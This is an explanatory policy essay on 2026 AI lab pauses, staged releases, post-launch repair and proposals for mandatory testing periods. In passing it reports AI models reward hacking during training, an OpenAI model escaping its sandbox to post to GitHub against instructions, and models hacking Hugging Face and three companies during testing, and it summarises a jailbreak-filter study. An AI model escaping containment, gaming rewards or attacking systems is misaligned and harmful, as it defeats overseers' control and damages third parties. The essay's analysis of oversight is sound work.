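OpenAI disclosed its first pause on 18 August. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed several pauses of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of scored tasks on which a model trains. Anthropic had probably already suspended some of this training when it told Axios that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's.

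The same post described slowdowns from before the summer's incidents. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff had been producing environments faster than they could check them, and during the freeze they flagged faults in more than 10 per cent. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. It did not say how much revenue it lost by doing so.

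On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists the other steps:

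- After restricting access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic held back general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse.
- It limited internal use of one frontier model until staff had tested it further.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens it had already moved.
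- It will extend the pre-training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would halve its lead. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress now equals about 12 weeks of progress a year earlier. But Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

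Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that they had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before. One day's trading is weak evidence, because other news also moves share prices, but the rise gives no sign that investors expected the delay to be very costly.

### The 14-day wait

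Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is intended to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Häggström (2026) called the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström supposes that once self-improvement takes off, models might need six more generations to reach dangerous abilities. Waiting 14 days each time would add only 84 days in total, while waiting 60 days would add nearly a year.

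The rule also gives testing only limited protection. It stops one use of a new model but does not require anyone to test the model during those two weeks, and it does not prevent a public release. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier. Still, the rule sets a fixed number of days, which none of the safety frameworks compared earlier guaranteed for testing. Anthropic could turn the wait into a testing period by giving evaluators access on the first day and requiring their results before it ends. Evaluators would then have ten working days, half of what the European code of practice treats as appropriate.

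### Which delays give testers more time

Delaying a public release gives testers more time if they already have the model and can keep using it. Delaying internal use can do the same, and it also protects the company from a model that staff have not finished testing. Delaying training usually gives testers no model to test, so it helps them only indirectly, if staff use the time to build better tests and safeguards.

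| Delay | Length | Effect on testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Release of OpenAI's gpt-oss | About three weeks | More time, which OpenAI said it needed for safety tests |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Two weeks | None directly |
| Release of OpenAI's Astra | Unknown | More tests of safeguards, though Apollo Research still had only three days |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | Ordinary testing stopped too, because nobody could run the models |
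| Outside cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's models | About a month at most | Less time, unless Anthropic also moved the launch |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | None directly |
| Anthropic's next pre-training run | At least six weeks | Time to prepare tests, but no model to try them on |
| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Until classifiers improved | More time |

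Pausing tests for safety reasons without delaying the launch can shorten testing as much as launching early. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it disclosed that it had paused and then resumed external cybersecurity evaluations. It had good reason to stop tests that could harm other people's computers, but if evaluators were due to test Fable 5.1 in August, they may have lost some of their time with it.

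A late start to training carries a similar risk. If Anthropic's next model started training six weeks late but customers and shareholders still expected it on the original date, managers could recover some of the time by cutting the final tests. A delay that helped safety early in development would then reduce it at the end. This is less likely because Anthropic has not announced a launch date, but OpenAI's delayed launch of o3 shows that it can happen.

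### Delays for weak performance or late training

Companies also miss launch dates because a model isn't good enough. Meta postponed both the first Llama 4 models and Behemoth, the largest in the family. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify a release. Elon Musk had said xAI would release Grok 3 by the end of 2024, but xAI did not finish pre-training until about the start of January and launched the model on 17 February 2025. Neither company presented its delay as a safety measure. Competition probably contributed to Meta's delay, since a disappointing model would have hurt the company's reputation.

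Google's delays in launching the first Gemini models had mixed causes. The Information reported in December 2023 that Google had called off launch events because the model did not reliably handle some questions in languages other than English. Google announced Gemini that month anyway but held back Ultra, its largest version, until February 2024. It said it was finishing safety checks, including red-teaming by outsiders, and improving the model. Those two months may have allowed more safety testing, but Google might have needed the time just to improve performance.

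### Reasons to doubt the companies' account

The companies say they slowed down because safety required it. Critics suspect they wanted good publicity, lacked computing power, felt secure in their lead or had to respond to the incidents.

Both companies probably acted partly for publicity. Gizmodo accused them of paying "lip service" to global guardrails while continuing development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that they seemed to be competing to look the most safety-conscious without slowing so much that they lost customers. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public. But publicity cannot easily explain Anthropic's April freeze, which the company described only four months later. If Anthropic's account is accurate, that freeze is better evidence of caution than an announcement made when public attention was high.

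The November delay is harder to judge. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pre-training and would spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. Anthropic had released new models three weeks before the announcement, so a natural gap is possible. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. The original training plan and records of how Anthropic used its computing power from November to January would settle the question. METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff, so it might be able to check.

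Computing power was scarce at OpenAI. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra was so high. Such a company loses less by pausing research, because it may be able to use the same chips to serve customers. However, that demand came after Astra's launch, so it cannot explain the summer pause. The September pause began on the day of an incident, which explains its timing better than the chip shortage does.

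A company with a secure lead would also lose less by being cautious, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Amodei's description of rivals a few months apart suggests that Anthropic didn't have such a lead. But OpenAI had lost two weeks of some training in the summer and 11 more days in the autumn, so Anthropic could slow down in November without falling as far behind as it would have if OpenAI had kept going. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm is more willing to stop if it sees its rival stop.

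Pressure after the incidents is the best explanation for the summer and September pauses. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. Both companies endorsed it, and some people in the industry credited it with the summer pauses. The safety reasons could still be true. A company learns from an incident that its models can cause more damage than it had assumed, and even a selfish company should then accept a longer delay.

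Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 also shows the limits of voluntary restraint. It had dropped its commitment to pause in February, so when it delayed a model in November, it could have chosen not to. Steven Adler, now at a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that companies must use the extra time to build serious preventive controls. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. On that view, a six-week delay is far too short, even if all the stated reasons for it are sincere.

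## Repairing after release and releasing in stages

Testers may miss faults that appear only when many people use the model, however long the company delays the launch. Defenders of early release therefore argue that a company can learn more by launching, watching and repairing quickly than by testing in private for longer. Simple arithmetic supports this argument for rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, while a product that handles 10 million conversations a day will produce it about ten times a day. But somebody has to notice the fault, and users bear the harm until the company repairs it.

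### From GPT-2 to "iterative deployment"

OpenAI tried a cautious version of this approach in 2019 with GPT-2, an early model that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company said it feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. It published the smallest version in February, a larger one in May and two more after that. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the four stages took nine months, while OpenAI and outside partners studied the risks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as a way to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse before it published the larger versions. The model may have been less dangerous than the company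 feared, though misuse of a downloaded model is also hard to detect.

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through its own servers, which let it monitor customers' use of the model and cut off their access. The company later wrote that the misuse it saw often differed from what it had feared most. This supports the case for learning from real use, because testers usually look for the misuse they expect.

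By 2025 OpenAI had made "iterative deployment" a general principle. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of progress. In the first, AI will one day leap from toy problems to changing the world, so developers should practice for that moment by treating today's models with great caution. OpenAI says it approached GPT-2 this way. In the second, progress is continuous and developers make the next model safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, rejected this account of GPT-2. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*, he said that the model's release was itself incremental and that the caution had been responsible. Both sides accept releasing in steps but disagree about how cautious the steps should be.

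OpenAI also applies the principle to internal use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model did things that the existing tests had not caught. It was told to post some results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted them on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up at such barriers. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that can halt a session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

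### How quickly companies can repair a model

Companies have several tools for limiting harm after a launch. The times in the table come from earlier cases where these exist, and the rest are rough estimates.

| Tool | How it works | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | The company rewrites the system prompt | Hours | The model keeps the same abilities and may not obey |
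| Rollback | Users return to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o in 2025 | The earlier version has to be safer |
| Usage limits | The company caps the length or number of conversations | Days for Bing in 2023 | Ordinary users lose access too |
| Filters | A classifier learns to block a new attack | Hours or days after someone detects it | Attackers adapt |
| Account monitoring | Software flags suspicious users, and staff investigate | Minutes to weeks | Some harm has usually happened already |
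| Bug bounties | Outsiders earn money for reporting faults | Unpredictable | A report does not repair anything |
| Vetted access | Only approved users get the riskier abilities | Immediate, if ready at launch | Fewer users find fewer faults |

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well filters can adapt to new jailbreaks. They tried six kinds of attack on three models, each behind a classifier that screened requests. For each kind, a language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of a single successful example, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these and on harmless requests. New attacks of the same kinds then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions of them less than 1/15 as often. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Most of the improvement came from the imitations. Without them, attacks of both sorts succeeded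 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent with the full set of imitations.

These results probably overstate what a company could achieve against determined attackers. The researchers prepared the altered attacks in advance, but real attackers can study the new filter and keep changing their methods. The study also assumed that the company could recognise a successful attack, and did not measure how long recognising one would take.

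Detecting an attack quickly can matter far more than repairing the filter quickly. Suppose attackers use a new jailbreak successfully 30 times a day, and the company takes 20 days to notice and one day to retrain its filter. By then, 630 attempts have succeeded. Retraining the filter in an hour would have prevented about 30 of these, while noticing the attack after two days would have prevented 540. Bug bounties and account monitoring are therefore at least as important as fast retraining. OpenAI uses its own models to look for abuse and has published findings with Microsoft about misuse by state-backed groups.

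### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic staged the rollout of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 partly to give defenders time to repair other people's software. The model could find serious security flaws unknown to the software's makers. On 7 April Anthropic gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme whose partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. It offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, as Willison noted. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that Amazon's cloud service admitted only listed organisations, with priority for companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software. An outsider's summary of the system card, *Project Glasswing*, adds that classifiers monitored these partners for misuse but did not block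 their requests. Safety therefore depended heavily on choosing trustworthy partners.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. It extended the programme to about 150 more organisations and promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them.

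Mythos Preview and its successors stayed restricted to vetted organisations, but Fable 5, which had new classifiers to block dangerous requests, became available to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the preview began. American export controls soon interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Nine weeks helped Anthropic prepare its classifiers, but software maintainers needed longer. According to Mostly Serious, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found when the company first described its abilities in detail. They would have had to fix more than 550 flaws a day to clear ten thousand in the 18 days between the May report and the launch of Fable 5. Many flaws were almost certainly still open when the public gained access to a similarly capable model, so a great deal depended on the classifiers.

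Anthropic alone could not decide how long this head start would last. It warned that other developers might release similar models without safeguards against misuse, and such a release would have ended the defenders' advantage at once. The rollout is also weak evidence that a small release finds faults in the model itself, since the main result was a list of flaws in other software. Security teams use a model differently from the public and would probably not have discovered, for example, how it responds to a lonely teenager.

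### Faults that repair cannot undo

A staged rollout fails if copies of the model get out early, because the company cannot recall them. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion on a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) points out that better safeguards on future models don't make old ones safer. Jailbreaking them may get easier as methods improve, and instructions for a biological weapon remain just as deadly.

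Removing the original post does not always reverse its effects either. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its long-running model had posted on GitHub, where people were competing to train a small model in as few steps as possible. Other competitors had already seen the method, and several later records credited it. That leak did no obvious damage, but a stolen password or a working attack would spread in the same way. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can directly cause substantial harm.

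A small rollout can also miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. If a model seriously harms one user in 50,000, a trial with 10,000 people has an 82 per cent chance of including no such case. At the same rate, the model would seriously harm 10,000 people among 500 million users. A two-week trial of any size would miss harm that takes months or, as with many drugs, years to appear.

Competition can shorten the stages of a rollout just as it can shorten testing. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that no standard time frame exists, and that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. GPT-2's staged release took nine months, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from limited to general release in 13 days. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that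 auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering report. Such a board could make a rollout more informative, but it could not stop a company from rushing unless it also controlled when the next stage began.

### Harm before any release

Staged releases and pre-launch tests are both based on the idea that the main danger comes when a model leaves the company. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thinks this is out of date. In a July 2026 post quoted by Axios, he wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

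Companies use their most capable models internally first, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, including Hobbhahn, predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Staff let these models run code and help build their successors. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), Hobbhahn cites Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. A misaligned model with this access could run copies of itself without permission or interfere with the training of the next model. Testers who examine only the final version shortly before launch may be months too late.

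METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had made much the same case 18 months earlier, and added that thieves could steal an unreleased model or employees could misuse it. A company can end the risk from public or internal use by stopping that use, but someone may still steal a trained model's weights even if nobody at the company is running the model.

The incidents of 2026 strongly support this argument. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that both companies acknowledged running the models without safeguards used on public versions. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face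 incident, which arose much earlier in development. More days of testing under the same conditions would only have given the models more chances to do damage.

Testing before launch still matters, because most customers cannot misuse a model until they have access to it. METR calls such testing probably necessary but insufficient. For a model that might act against its developer, the more important deadlines for testing are the start of training with access to tools and the first day of staff use. Companies can rush to these stages too, since a stronger model speeds up their own research, and outsiders cannot tell from release dates whether they have. Outsiders could examine a model at these earlier points without delaying a launch. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post from Apollo Research, argues that reviewers can assess training while it is under way. In November, Apollo's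 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI studying training, evaluations and internal use. Apollo has an interest in recommending work it does itself, but METR's earlier argument and the incidents support the recommendation.

Delaying only the public release could make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models leaves outsiders unable to see what AI can do, while the company uses its best model to build a stronger one. The essay dates the first internal use of Mythos to 24 February, 105 days before Fable 5 launched. It recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use, though it accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes barring companies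 from using unreleased models for their own research. That rule would close the gap, but each day of testing before launch would hold up research as well as sales, giving companies another reason to cut testing short.

### When repair can replace testing

Releasing early and repairing quickly works best when people notice a fault soon, each occurrence does little harm, and the company can still change the model. The table applies these conditions to several kinds of fault.

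| Fault | When people notice | Harm from one case | Can the company repair every copy? | Is repair enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd pictures of historical figures | Hours or days | Small | Yes | Yes |
| A jailbreak that produces insults | Days or weeks | Small | Yes, until attackers adapt | Usually |
| Flattery of distressed users | Days for the tone, months for some effects | Usually small, sometimes severe | Yes | No, some testing has to come first |
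| Help with a biological weapon | Perhaps only after an attack | Possibly catastrophic | Yes, if the model runs only on its servers | No |
| Dangerous abilities in a downloadable model | Varies | Possibly severe | No | No |
| Attacks on other computers during training | Days or months | Possibly severe | It can stop the model but not undo the attack | No, safeguards have to come before training |

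Even where repair is enough, each repair needs its own test. UK AISI also recommends retesting a released system after significant changes to it, such as new tools or further training, and when outside developments let users get new abilities out of it. Where repair is not enough, a staged rollout can help by limiting how many people a fault reaches, provided the company decides beforehand which findings would stop the next stage.

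Quick repair also depends on work done before launch. The company needs monitoring that detects faults, staff to investigate them and an earlier version ready to restore. If it rushes the launch by cutting that preparation along with the tests, it will be slower to find and fix the faults it missed.

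## Proposals to protect testing time

A company that takes time to test a model and prepare for repairs can lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Several proposals would remove this reward for rushing. Governments could make every company test for a minimum period, ask for early access to new models, or block a launch until the model passes a test. Companies could also agree among themselves to wait.

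### What a delay costs

The main economic objection comes from Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, he points out that a developer recovers much of the enormous cost of training a model in the few months after release. Rivals then catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay cuts into those few months. Ball disclosed in the essay that he would be joining OpenAI.

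A delay can cost an AI company far less if its rivals must wait too. Suppose a new model earns $200 million a week at launch, and this falls steadily to zero over 20 weeks as rivals release better models, for a total of $2 billion. If the company launches four weeks late and its rivals keep to their dates, it misses the four best weeks and loses about $720 million. If a rule makes every company wait four weeks, the rivals' better models also arrive four weeks later, so the company still earns the full $2 billion. It loses mainly the interest from receiving that income four weeks later, which is about $15 million at 10 per cent a year.

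A shared four-week wait need not slow the pace of releases either, even though it is more than half the recent gap between them. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at about 170 days in 2023 and 49 days in early 2026. A company can train its next model while it waits, so each launch would come four weeks later without the gaps growing. Users would still get every improvement later, including people who need a better model to defend their computers. Ball adds that developers need large-scale use to learn how to make safeguards less restrictive without making them less safe.

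### Minimum testing periods

On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI launched o3, Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI, on the principle that safety shouldn't put a company behind its competitors. A company that can't launch until day 20 gains little by rushing its tests into five days.

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to such a rule, but its figure of 20 business days has limited legal force. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them but doesn't say for how many days, and signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and companies that do so must show compliance another way.

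The wording miclchen quotes also allows exceptions, since it describes the period only as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". A signatory that gave its evaluators ten days might have to justify this to the European Commission, but would not automatically have broken the law. If the Commission found a breach of the Act, it could fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, about twice what the company in the example would lose by waiting alone.

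AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, also uses 20 business days, but for "substantially novel systems". A shorter period for small updates would avoid wasting time, but it would also give companies a reason to call a new model an update. OpenAI's dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review shows that this label can be uncertain.

A minimum testing period also needs a clear starting point. If it starts with the first checkpoint, a company can hand over an early version, keep training and launch a model the testers have barely tested. If it starts with the final version and restarts after every change, a company that finds a fault in the fourth week has a reason not to fix it, because the fix would delay the launch. A sensible compromise would restart the full period after training that could change the model's abilities, but add only a few days for a stricter filter.

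Twenty days can also pass with little testing. Evaluators who share one slow connection, or who cannot use a version of the model with refusals removed, may get less done in a month than a well-equipped team does in a week. A rule would therefore have to specify evaluators' access as well as the number of days.

American state laws do not set a minimum testing period. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither prevents a company from planning only two days of tests. SB 53 could still protect testing time indirectly. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so the state could enforce a 20-day minimum if a company included one. But the company could later remove the minimum as long as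 it published the change and its reasons, and a $1 million fine is tiny compared with the $720 million in the example.

### Early access for the government

According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 requires federal agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners".

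The phrase "up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still comply with the order. R&D World reports that the figure had come down from 90 days. The order also explicitly avoids creating a licence requirement, so the government has no stated penalty for a company that declines.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, applying export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had launched publicly three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5, but it led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. They returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

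Lee wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that observers had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, but OpenAI's experience suggested it was not. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called this "bad news" and that the administration had approved a broad launch by 8 July. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

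This is good evidence that a government can delay a launch even when the company faces strong competition, but much weaker evidence that the delay improved testing. Ball wrote that the administration itself did not seem to know which safety standards a company had to meet. At US CAISI, the government's testing institute, senior officials had dismissed an experienced new director within days, and the other staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the crisis. Early access gives the government's specialists time to test, but it produces no results if they can't work.

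This kind of delay also costs companies more than a fixed one because they can't predict how long it will last. A company can plan its advertising, computing capacity and customer contracts around a 20-day wait, but not if officials might approve the model tomorrow or in three months. Conner reported that by October the administration still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

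Critics on both the right and the left fear that officials could use such power for other ends. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including restrictions on speech. The liberal Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's campaign organisation early access to a model, or holding back a model that competes with a family investment. It notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. This doesn't prove that the June action was retaliation, and the Center accepts that the action may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review of any restriction, and possibly to give itself a way to overturn one.

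Another objection is that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues. OpenAI also said that this kind of access should not become the long-term default. The risk is real if a restriction is open-ended or bars all foreign customers.

A fixed four-week wait would do less damage. Chinese companies would gain at most four weeks on American releases, and the gain would not grow with each new model unless the rule also delayed training or research. American companies would keep selling their existing models during the wait. In early June, OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, while DeepSeek charged $0.87 for V4-Pro, so customers who chose GPT-5.5 were probably paying for quality or trust. A month's delay in releasing its successor would give most of them little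 reason to leave. The rule could also cover every model sold in the United States, including Chinese ones, though it would do little about downloadable copies.

### Launches that depend on a test

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Developers of models above a certain level of computing power would have to let a qualified third party test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation authorised and inspected by the government. The government could then block or reverse a release. To limit political misuse, Amodei would confine this power to the four dangers and add protections against favouritism.

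The proposal protects testing time without setting a number of days, because a company that rushes the tests can launch earlier only if its model passes. But this works only if an unfinished test counts as a failure. If the government must prove that a model is dangerous before it can block a launch, a company still benefits from giving testers too little time to find that proof.

In November, Amodei extended the plan to earlier stages of development. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. The government could also block training or internal use. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, so they would not have to start from scratch when a release candidate arrived, which could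 save days when time is shortest.

In September, OpenAI also asked Congress for binding rules, including testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before release, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. On 30 November it proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not propose a first threshold, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This score could help decide when a company needs to stop and test, but it does not show whether the testing is complete.

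An earlier OpenAI plan had a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the company had specified preemption, a federal override of state laws, in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the plan depended on. If Congress passed the plan as written, companies could escape state rules before anyone was ready to test their models. Amodei, by contrast, wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

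Building the testing system would be hard even with a good law. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The FAA's mandatory certification is also an imperfect model, because it did not keep competitive pressure from affecting the people who certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had delegated much of that work to Boeing's own employees while the company was hurrying to compete with Airbus. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation in 2020 blamed both the production pressure and the weak oversight.

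Ball prefers government-licensed private auditors, partly because they could pay technical experts more and buy computing power faster than an agency could. They would examine the company continuously instead of approving each model, so no launch would have to wait for them. Ball acknowledges that at first they would mainly check whether a company followed its own safety framework. None of the five frameworks compared earlier sets a minimum testing time, so the auditors would have no minimum to enforce. They could still discover that a company had skipped tests it had promised to run.

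A company that lost its certificate under Ball's plan might also lose government contracts, insurance or protection from some lawsuits. Amodei opposes offering protection from lawsuits. He argues that obeying AI safety laws should not shield a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and supports. Keeping liability would give companies a reason to continue testing after they had met the legal minimum.

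Mandatory testing could also favour large firms. A start-up with only one model has nothing to sell while it waits for a result, whereas OpenAI can keep selling older models. Amodei's computing threshold would exempt most small developers, but Ball objects that training is becoming more efficient so quickly that a capability needing huge computing power today will need much less within 18 months. A fixed threshold would therefore exempt increasingly dangerous models, while lowering it would subject smaller firms to testing. Governments could reduce the burden on small developers by paying for their tests, or by allowing a shorter test when a model is no more capable than one that has already passed.

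The rules could especially help the leading company, which would stay ahead while everyone waited. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked to slow it down. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't justify rejecting a minimum that binds Anthropic too.

The rules may not take effect soon. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to act on AI. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

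### Agreements among companies

Companies could also agree to pause together, which would remove the reward for rushing. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that starts when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Its developer pauses some of its work and tells the other participants, which pause related work. The companies study the danger and resume once they have adequate safeguards. A company that tests carefully and finds a serious problem therefore doesn't fall behind its competitors.

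Alaga and Schuett describe several ways to make companies keep their commitments to pause. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, or hire the same auditor and let it decide when they must pause. Governments could also make the scheme compulsory. Under the voluntary versions, a company that is about to launch a safe model has a strong reason to leave the scheme when a rival's model fails a safety test. As Amodei wrote in November, a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

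The July 2026 staff letter, which had 1,134 signatures by Constantin's count, shows that many people inside the companies would support coordination. But the signers asked for a general power to slow development, which would not by itself give testers a set number of days with each model.

Antitrust law makes private agreements between AI companies risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include an agreement to delay new products. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could argue that a shared testing standard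 improves a product, as many industrial standards do, but an agreement about launch dates would be harder to defend.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power, but it also asks rival companies to agree on limits. Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by jointly asking for a law, which American rules generally allow, or by each adopting a testing period independently. Congress could also create a narrow exemption for safety agreements and have an agency supervise them, so that companies could not use the exemption to keep prices high.

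The table compares the main proposals. Only the European code sets a minimum number of days, and it is also the only one in force that is backed by substantial fines.

| Proposal | Who has to comply | When the clock starts | How long it runs | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
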